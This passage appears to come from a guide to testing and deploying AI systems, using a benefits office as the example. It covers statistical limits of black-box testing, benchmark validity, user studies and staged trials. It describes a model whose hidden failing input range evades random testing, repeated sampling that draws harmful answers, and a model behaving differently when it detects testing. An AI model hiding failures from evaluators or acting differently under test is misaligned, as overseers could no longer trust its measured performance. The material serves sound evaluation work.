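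3. If *T*(2*M* + 1) is no more than a quarter of 2^*n*, the evaluator misses the block at least three times in four and sees the same correct answers as it would from the perfect model.
4. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both models. An estimate of *M* or less is too low for the faulty model by more than *M*, and a higher estimate is too high for the perfect one by more than *M*.
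5. Over both results of the coin toss, the evaluator is therefore wrong at least three times in eight.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs of 40 binary digits. If *M* is 1,000, the faulty model fails on 2,001 of them. About 137 million queries would still be too few to reliably distinguish it from a model that never fails.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because all those answers are the same. Knowing that the model is a fairly simple program does not help either, because the faulty one only has to check whether a number lies between two limits. The theorem is about small logic circuits, but Wu and colleagues expect similar results for language models.

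If every input is equally likely, the faulty model fails about once in 549 million uses. An office that handled 100,000 claims a year would expect one failure every 5,500 years, which is too rare to justify rejecting the system. By the rule of three, 137 million random tests without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 46 million, which is also a satisfactory limit. For an office that cares about its usual error rate, the theorem is no reason to distrust random testing.

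The reply does not hold if someone searches for failures. A claimant who finds wording that inflates an award can use it again and tell other people. An attacker may only need to repeat the same request to a language model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. One small Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it gave its most likely response. In 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

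Real use can also concentrate on the inputs that fail. The 2,001 failing inputs may all describe people who changed jobs under a transitional rule, and a factory closure could bring in hundreds of such claims in a week. Sometimes a single failure is unacceptable, for example if a model that controls payments could empty the office's account. Even rare failures can also become regular under heavy use. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will produce about one a day if it receives a million queries a day.

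An evaluator who knows more about the model can sometimes rule out every failure with few tests. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, 20 random tests will expose a wrong one with more than 99.9999 per cent probability. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model, but the office has it for its award calculator because it can inspect the code. It can therefore reserve black-box testing for the reading and the choice of rule.

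### Getting more from the same number of tests

The office can do much better than a plain random sample if it uses what it already knows about its claims. The simplest method is stratified testing, in which the office divides the claims into kinds and tests each kind separately. A kind that makes up one claim in 100 will appear about three times in a random sample of 300. If the model handles all three correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for that kind is still 63 per cent. If the office adds 300 claims of that kind and the model handles them all correctly, the limit falls to 1 per cent. The office can still calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each kind by its share of the real workload. This is worth doing for the kinds of claim where an error would harm people most.

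The office can also limit what it needs to prove. *READY or Not* (2026) assesses AI agents that handle a case alone only if a score is above a threshold, and otherwise send it to a person. The threshold comes from one set of cases and stays fixed while the agents work through 375 others. The calculated 95 per cent limit applies only to the cases an agent handled alone. If there were 200 of these and all were correct, the limit on their failure rate would be about 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for 375 correct cases. For the other cases, the method assumes a success rate for human review, which an office would have to measure for itself.

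Adaptive testing uses early results to decide what to test next. *CORE-RL* suggests adding tests only while the early results leave a realistic chance of meeting the target. If three of the office's first 50 claims fail, there is little point in testing hundreds more before fixing the system. The office should write down its stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes a lucky pass more likely.

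Results from older models can guide the search too. Wan and Wang ranked their combinations by how often other models had failed on them. The first 25 tests in this order found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, far more than the covering arrays found. An office that replaces its model could start with the combinations the old one failed on. These failures are useful for repairs, but the office needs a separate random sample to estimate how often claims go wrong, because it chose these tests for their difficulty.

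Earlier evidence can reduce the number of failure-free tests the office needs, if it states how much it trusts that evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses this for cases with no observed failures. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a judgement about the failure rate and updates it after each test. In a cautious version, the assessor makes only a partial judgement and assumes the least favourable case for the rest.

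Suppose the office is 80 per cent confident, before testing, that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly one in 1,000 if the office is right and just above 1 per cent if it is wrong. Even then, 173 claims without a failure would make the office 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than 1 per cent. If it starts only 50 per cent confident, it needs 326, more than the 299 required by the rule of three. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the initial confidence is justified. Good results from a previous model doing the same job would justify it better than the new model's score on a general benchmark.

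### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may want to know about failures so rare that none appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts them from the test queries that came closest to failing. A model's answer to the same query can vary, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad answer. The paper measures these probabilities for a few hundred or a thousand queries and uses the ten highest to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

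Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a bad answer that only one query in *n* exceeds. The forecast relies on −log *Q*(*n*) falling approximately as a power of *n*. Suppose that one query in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) has then fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in *n*, it will be about 1.8 when *n* is 100,000. The worst query in a set of that size would then produce a bad answer about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no bad answers.

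Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether a danger is remote or likely, but they are much too imprecise to show that a system meets a particular limit. Across all test sizes, 34 per cent of the forecasts of the worst query's risk were too low.

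Measuring small probabilities by sampling alone takes very many answers. Angell and colleagues reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make bad answers more common, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is a tool for developers. It also relies on another model to classify answers as bad, and those classifications can be wrong.

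A single query provides limited evidence because small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase harmful requests, that probability sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. They could still predict the worst risk among unseen requests fairly accurately by measuring many paraphrases, because the unseen requests came from the same collection as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues also assume that tested and unseen requests come from the same collection, and their largest forecasts covered sets about 1,000 times the size of the test. Neither team tested whether the forecasts hold when people ask for different things.

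## How well benchmark scores predict performance in use

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for cases like those tested, so even a perfect score on benchmark questions puts no limit on the share of claims that the benefits office's system will get wrong. The office needs separate evidence that models with better scores also do better in use before it can learn anything from a public benchmark about how the system will handle its claims.

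### Ranking models and forecasting a success rate

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and predictive validity is how well its scores forecast results in actual use. A test can be strong in one and weak in the other. A benchmark that asks for the number of days between two dates may measure date arithmetic perfectly, yet predict the accuracy of benefit awards poorly if most wrong awards begin with the choice of the wrong date. A general-knowledge quiz doesn't test claims handling, but its scores might still predict the accuracy of awards fairly well, because newer and larger models tend to be better at both. That prediction can fail without warning, for example if a developer trains a model specially for the quiz, which raises its score without improving its awards.

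Some tests predict how models will rank in use but not how well each will do. Suppose three models score 95, 90 and 80 per cent on a benchmark and get 88, 80 and 62 per cent of the office's claims right. The order is the same, so the benchmark would help the office draw up a shortlist. But if the office expected the best model to get 95 per cent of claims right, it would plan for five wrong letters in every 100 when the actual number would be 12.

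Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line. In this example it is above 0.99, although every score is well above the success rate it is supposed to predict. To turn a score into a forecast, somebody has to measure several models both on the benchmark and at the job, and then fit a line. The typical error of a forecast from that line is roughly

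σ √(1 − *r*²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' success rates at the job and *r* is the correlation. If σ is 10 percentage points and *r* is 0.9, the typical error is about 4.4 points. That is accurate enough to rule out a weak model, but an office that needs 99 per cent of its awards to be right can't rely on it.

### What benchmark designers check

Most benchmark designers have not tried to show that scores predict performance in use. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Only 53.4 per cent of the benchmark articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. When comparing results, 16.0 per cent used a statistical test or an uncertainty estimate.

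Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5 per cent used only constructed ones. Some items come from real sources but still differ in important ways from the work the model will do. For example, one popular mathematics exam doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. The worked examples in official benefits guidance may have the same problem if they use round monthly wages.

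In 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks in the review, the designers defined the ability they were measuring as a combination of several others. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend also measuring each component separately, because you can't tell from a single score which one failed. A test may also require a skill that its designers did not mean to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, and a model that can solve the problem may still be marked wrong for its formatting.

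When two reviewers judged the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still predict performance in use well, but a deployer would have to find out whether it does.

### Evidence that scores carry over

Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard whose operator tests every model the same way. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step jobs using software tools. The main analysis used 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

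Zhu used factor analysis, which estimates unobserved quantities that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. One general factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. This factor was closely related to release date, and therefore much of it reflects newer models being better at nearly everything.

Zhu then held out each work-like benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average score on those 11 explained 77 per cent of the variation in the held-out scores. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 81 per cent. This modest gain appeared with simple linear methods, which worked best, but with methods based on decision trees the average predicted better than the three factors.

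This is good evidence that a general score helps to rank models. It is weaker evidence that the score can forecast a model's performance, because explaining 77 per cent of the variation still leaves a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. Zhu also relied on work-like benchmarks and did not measure how the models performed in workplaces.

The office would also be choosing among models released at about the same time, which makes the general factor less useful. Similarly, height predicts reading ability quite well among children aged five to twelve, but hardly at all among children of the same age. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the general factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all.

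There is also evidence that a synthetic benchmark can predict performance on real questions. For *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 475 worlds in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. They asked 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to forecast how each world would develop, infer hidden facts about it and predict the effects of changes. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with their results on leaderboards for forecasting real events.

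Each of these correlations came from only four to six models. With four models, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.79 or higher about one time in ten. When Li, Yu and colleagues pooled the comparisons, they found a correlation of 0.73, and one that strong would arise by chance less than one time in 100. So the relationship is probably real, though its strength is uncertain.

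The combined score hid large differences between abilities. GLM-5.3 was the best of the 11 models at forecasting quantities such as a civilization's economy, but it did slightly worse than chance at ranking the civilizations by hidden traits such as aggression. In a smaller experiment, four models advised another model playing the game. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at plain forecasting, but its advice appeared to make the player's plans slightly worse, while advice from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved them. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. Still, if the office consults a benchmark with several parts, it should look at the part most like its own decisions before the total.

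Results are more uneven for benchmarks of common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on four commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should require the same kind of understanding. Benchmark scores best predicted how well models tracked someone's mistaken belief and followed physical changes through a story. They barely predicted how well models recognised sarcasm or a speaker's emotion. On average, a model's rank changed by six places out of 23 between a benchmark and a task.

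Gevers and Daelemans also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, two with faulty questions removed and two with questions reworded. The repaired versions were no better at predicting the eight tasks, so repairing a benchmark does not necessarily make it more useful. One original benchmark predicted the mistaken-belief task much better than its reworded version did, with a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.35. However, some of the eight tasks had fewer than 100 questions, and the models came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the individual correlations may not hold for current models.

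### When people use the model

In all of these comparisons, the model received a complete question and its answer was the final result. In practice, a person often decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this kind of use with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then named possible conditions and chose what to do.

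When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

The models' knowledge was lost at two points in the conversations. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below the models' results on the full scenarios, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean, Payne and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them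 correct, and the conditions that users finally listed were only slightly more accurate.

Two common kinds of test failed to predict these results. Bean, Payne and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from a medical exam benchmark and found little correlation between the models' scores and users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right.

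They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people. Their results also failed to show which scenarios real people would find difficult. For naming conditions, the two sets of results were unrelated. For choosing a course of action, real people did only about two or three points better on scenarios where the simulated patients did 10 points better, and even that difference was uncertain.

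The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill, and the 2024 experiment used models that are now old. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but considered it unclear whether the people using them would do better too. The main lesson for the benefits office applies however much a model knows. If officers describe a claim in their own words instead of giving the model the file, an officer who doesn't realise that a new partner affects the award has no reason to mention one.

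Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made a similar comparison with hands-on work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

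The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because with so few successes it would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing only about a third of the time. People with access to models still got further through most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence is consistent with anything from slight harm to considerable help, but it is hard to reconcile with the very large effect that the written tests might suggest.

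One explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions and know which terms to use, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. For one of the tasks, participants who used the models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching a procedure teaches things a written description does not.

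Participants used models available in mid-2025 and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the risk from the most capable models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are becoming more experienced at using them.

### When the grader's standard differs from the job's

Software development has unusually good data on what graders miss, because many benchmarks use real changes to public projects. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the model's solution, called a patch. In a real project, the maintainers responsible for the code also read a patch before they accept it.

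In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written patches, so METR used that figure as the baseline. A model whose patches they accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

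After this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 points lower than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. An automated test can't check a convention that nobody has written into it, and a model may have no information about the convention either.

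The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that more recent models might give different results. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually receive comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. This also matters when the office tests draft letters, because an officer may be able to approve far fewer of them immediately than after one round of comments.

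Expert approval is still only a substitute for the result that matters. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 AI agents' patches that maintainers had accepted. Their odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times those of people's patches in the same projects. At the time of approval, the patches that would need fixing were hard to distinguish from the rest. An officer who approves a benefits letter may also miss errors that emerge only months later, when the claimant appeals.

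Graders can also reject correct work. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended after finding flaws in SWE-bench Verified. An automated review with human checks found that 200 of the 731 tasks were faulty, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

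Some of the tests required details that the instructions had not mentioned, and some instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults make a capable model look worse than it is. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The effect of these faults depends on the model, so they do not simply cancel out. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have solved some of these properly, but we can't tell how many from the score.

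Much of the trouble came from using records of people's work to test models, which those people never intended. Developers had often settled the details of a change in long discussions, and the written problem description left those details out. The office's closed claims could have the same weakness. An officer may have phoned an employer to confirm a date and never recorded the call. If the office gives the model only the papers and marks it wrong for choosing another date, the score reflects missing context rather than a lack of ability.

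Easily graded tasks may also overstate progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement.

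### Whether the model saves time

An organisation that adopts a model often wants its staff to work faster, and a benchmark of what the model can do alone doesn't measure that. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial, measured how AI affected developers' speed on real tasks. As Davison describes in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, 16 experienced developers listed work they needed to do on active software projects they had contributed to for years. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most chose the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

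The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). At the time, leading models could solve about 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Neither the benchmark scores nor the developers' own impressions would have predicted the slowdown.

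This result is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

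METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Lower pay may have put off other developers, and some found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

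This problem may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports not submitting important or daunting tasks, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended tasks were also hard to fit into the study, even though AI might have saved more time on them.

METR now concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but it can't say by how much. Surveys do not settle the question. In one that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

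The benefits office should therefore record how long claims take and how many go wrong before its officers start using the model. Once they rely on it, the office may struggle as much as METR did to get a fair comparison.

### Finding the cause of a gap

In an invented example, a supplier shows the office a test in which the system gets 97 per cent of claims right, but officers who try it on closed claims get only 84 per cent right. The office can look for the cause of the gap by starting with the supplier's test and changing one condition at a time until it matches the officers' trial.

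| Test | Claims right | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's generated claims, marked by a program | 97% | |
| The same letters, marked by senior officers | 94% | The grader |
| A random sample of closed claims, complete files, marked by senior officers | 90% | The cases |
| The same closed claims, with officers asking the questions | 84% | The users |

The largest loss comes from how officers use the system, so a model with a better benchmark score might not help much. The office would probably gain more by having the system read the whole file or giving officers a fixed list of questions. If the largest loss had come with the change of grader, the office would instead have to ask the supplier for a stricter test.

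The office can attribute the six points to the users only under these conditions. The causes can interact. For example, officers might lose fewer points on the supplier's tidy claims than on real ones. The office should also be cautious about a difference of three or four points unless it has tested many claims, because chance alone could produce it.

The four-point drop on closed claims has several possible explanations. The office could test whether the system lacked context by adding its internal guidance and any missing notes to the files that went wrong, then running them again. It could look for faulty items by having two officers decide each of these claims independently, without seeing the recorded award. If they agree with the system and not with the file, the answer key is probably wrong. The officers should check some of the claims marked as right in the same way. Any remaining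 errors may occur because the office's claims are harder than the supplier's, which it can check by comparing results on claims of the same kind. A gap can also arise because a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The office can use its own results to learn which public benchmarks are worth consulting. Each time it considers a new model, it could run the same few hundred closed claims and record the result beside the model's public scores. Three or four models are too few to establish a reliable correlation, but the office may already see that a much better public score made no difference to results on its claims. It should then add results from live work, beginning with any silent trial, because results on closed claims, like benchmark scores, only predict how a model will do on new claims.

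## Trials in the real setting and staged release

An organisation can move from closed cases to full use through a series of trials, each adding something the previous one left out. For the benefits office, the usual steps would be as follows.

| Step | What goes in | What staff measure | What it can newly detect | Whom an error can harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Closed claims | Share of awards and letters that are right | Trouble with real documents | Nobody, if the files stay private |
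| Silent trial | Live claims, with the output hidden from officers | Agreement with officers' decisions, speed, breakdowns | Late or missing papers, new kinds of claim, faulty connections | Nobody, if the system can only read |
| Supervised pilot | Live claims handled by a few officers, who review every draft | Errors in final letters, changes to drafts, time per claim | Officers who ignore drafts or trust them too much | Claimants in the pilot, when an officer misses an error |
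| Randomised comparison | Live claims, with chance deciding which officers get drafts | Difference in errors and time between the groups | Whether the drafts caused the difference | Claimants in whichever group does worse |
| Gradual widening | A growing share of all claims | Errors in a random sample, appeals, complaints | Effects of heavy load, rare claims, fading attention | A growing number of claimants |

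To replay closed claims fairly, the office has to rebuild each file as it stood on the day of the decision. If an employer corrected a date months later, during an appeal, the complete file gives the model information that the officer didn't have when deciding the claim.

In a silent trial, the model reads each claim when the officer does, so it can't see papers that arrive later. But the trial has to be long. An office that receives 100,000 claims a year needs nearly four months to collect 300 claims of a kind that makes up one in 100. The trial also has to run past the yearly change in benefit rates to test how the system handles that change.

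Officers must not see the model's output during a silent trial, because it could change their decisions. Sometimes the model will be right and the officer wrong. The office should compare the two decisions soon after each letter goes out and correct any wrong award, so that nobody loses money for the sake of the trial.

### The Epic sepsis model

In a well-known example, a model came into wide use in American hospitals before local testing. Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software, offered the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a conventional prediction model, not a language model. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

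Researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. At an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its scores crossed that threshold in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

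The study covered one hospital system. It measured predictions, so it doesn't show whether alerts helped or harmed patients. But a hospital could have made the same comparison before turning on the alerts.

Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted how often the model flagged cases that doctors had missed. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7 per cent of the total, who had not received antibiotics promptly. The benefits office should make a similar count in its silent trial, because a model adds little if it flags only the errors that officers already catch.

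### Two trials at Penda Health

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced a language model more gradually. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one offered optional advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could still decide what to do.

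Penda first audited 100 visits that had used an earlier version of the tool. Its staff found no harmful advice in the 99 visits they could assess. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with harmful advice in up to 3 per cent of visits. Clinicians used that version in only about 60 per cent of visits, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically in the background.

Penda then randomly gave the new version to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in what Penda called shadow mode, recording its alerts without showing them. In the first month, staff who sat in on visits found a problem that testing before the rollout had not revealed: the advice was arriving too late because so many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

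The shadow mode also revealed that clinicians often missed the alerts or did not act on them, although the alerts were generally sound. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. After the repairs, and after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent in the other. A silent trial alone would have shown that the alerts were sound, but not that showing them to clinicians initially made little difference.

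The study included nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors graded the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or about 5.5 and 7 fewer errors per 100 visits. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent, which could have been chance.

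There are reasons to be cautious about the benefit. When two doctors graded the same visit for errors, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They graded written records, so the tool could have improved the grades by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes, without improving the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

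A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinician did not.

Adjusting for clinic and clinician reversed this difference. The adjusted odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or a slight harm. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

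Expert reviewers again rated the notes and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool and found no sign that it had harmed anyone. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that detecting a modest gain in patients' health in this setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

The safety result applies to the tool and the clinicians together. The reviewers judged 4.2 per cent of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians followed the advice fully in fewer than a fifth of those cases. The trial therefore does not support letting the tool act alone.

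### A trial for the benefits office

The office can measure its main result more directly than a clinic can, because a correct award is most of what matters to the claimant. Its trial should still include claims as they arrive, with their handwritten notes and missing pages, plus extra claims of the rare kinds where errors would do the most damage. If the office excludes any claims, it should decide the reasons beforehand and count the excluded claims, since the results won't apply to claims of that kind.

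The office could randomise either which claims get a draft or which officers receive drafts. If it randomises claims, each officer will handle some with drafts and some without, and what officers learn from the drafts will affect their other work. Penda saw this kind of learning among clinicians with the tool, whose share of visits triggering a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent. The share did not fall among the other clinicians. Randomising officers keeps the two groups separate, but it requires more claims.

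Suppose officers working alone get 5 per cent of letters wrong, and the office wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 3 per cent. With independent letters, it needs about 1,500 in each group. Letters from the same officer tend to be alike, so it has to multiply that number by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of letters from each officer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same officer. With 100 letters each and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, and the office needs about 4,500 letters from 45 officers in each group. If it only wants to save time, it has to show that drafts don't make the letters worse. Ruling out a rise of more than one percentage point takes nearly 5,900 letters in each group even before this multiplication.

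Senior officers from outside the project should grade the final letters. They should work out the award from the papers before reading the letter, and all letters should have the same layout so that graders can't tell which began as drafts. Graders should record each error and how much money it cost. Two people should grade some of the letters independently, as doctors did for about a quarter of the graded visits at Penda, so that the office knows how far to trust the grades.

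A language model should not be the only grader. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the Penda records, its grades showed a 21.5 per cent reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors' grades showed 12.7 per cent.

### When to stop

Before the first claim, the office should write down what result will end the trial. Managers will want to look at the figures every week, but an ordinary statistical test allows for only one look. If the drafts make no difference, a test at the usual 5 per cent level will wrongly show one 5 per cent of the time when the office applies it once, at the end. If the office applies the test at five evenly spaced points and stops the first time it shows a difference, the chance of a false result rises to about 14 per cent, and with 20 looks to about 25 per cent.

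A sequential test allows for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under a method the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, an office that plans five looks would stop only if a result at least as extreme as the one observed had less than a 1.6 per cent chance of occurring when the drafts make no difference. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent.

In the supervised pilot, the office needs a rule that can react after every letter. Suppose it can accept 1 per cent of final letters being wrong but not 3 per cent. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. After *w* wrong letters and *c* correct ones, the ratio is

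*L* = (0.03/0.01)^*w* × (0.97/0.99)^*c*.

Each wrong letter triples *L*, and each correct one lowers it by about 2 per cent. The office stops the pilot if *L* reaches 19 and moves on if *L* falls to 1/19. With these limits, the office has about a 5 per cent chance of stopping when the true error rate is 1 per cent, and about the same chance of moving on when it is 3 per cent.

The pilot stops if three of the first 20 letters are wrong, four of the first 75, or five of the first 129. It succeeds after 145 correct letters in a row, or after 200 letters with one error. Success makes a 3 per cent error rate unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the rate is below 1 per cent.

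The ratio counts all errors equally, so the office should also list events that would stop the pilot immediately, such as a wrongful refusal that leaves a family without money.

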